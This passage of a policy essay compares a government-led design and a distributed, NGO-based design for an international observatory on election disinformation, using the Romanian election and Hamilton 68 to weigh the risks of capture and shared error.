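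In the later version, the Observatory is a distributed network of universities, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions. Its purpose is to standardise evidence and help others respond faster, "rather than impose top-down reputational penalties". Members would work with narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data, which approved researchers could analyse independently. Journalists and whistleblowers would supply other evidence. Only severe cross-border cases would go to an impartial international investigation, and national regulators could use its published reports to justify penalties.

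The obvious objection to the first design is that governments may themselves be the manipulators. The paper describes domestic politicians as among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and says they may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. A government with a delegate on the board could delay a finding against itself or press for one against its opponents. In Romania, for example, if the press reports are right, a party in government paid for part of the campaign that helped Georgescu, so a Romanian delegate would have helped judge an incident involving their own government.

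The distributed version reduces this danger because no single government could stop every member from publishing. It would also be weaker, because nobody could compel a platform to cooperate and members might reach different conclusions in the days before a vote. Independence from government doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the people behind Hamilton 68 were not officials. If every member relied on the same flawed list, their agreement would make the mistake more convincing.

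The later design is still better, provided that at least two members examine the accounts separately before the network confirms an incident. They should publish enough evidence for outsiders to challenge the finding, and correct any mistake as prominently as they announced the finding. This would take days or weeks, so the network could rarely stop a campaign that needs only one evening. It could help a court or regulator more, by giving judges verified evidence before they decide whether a result should stand.
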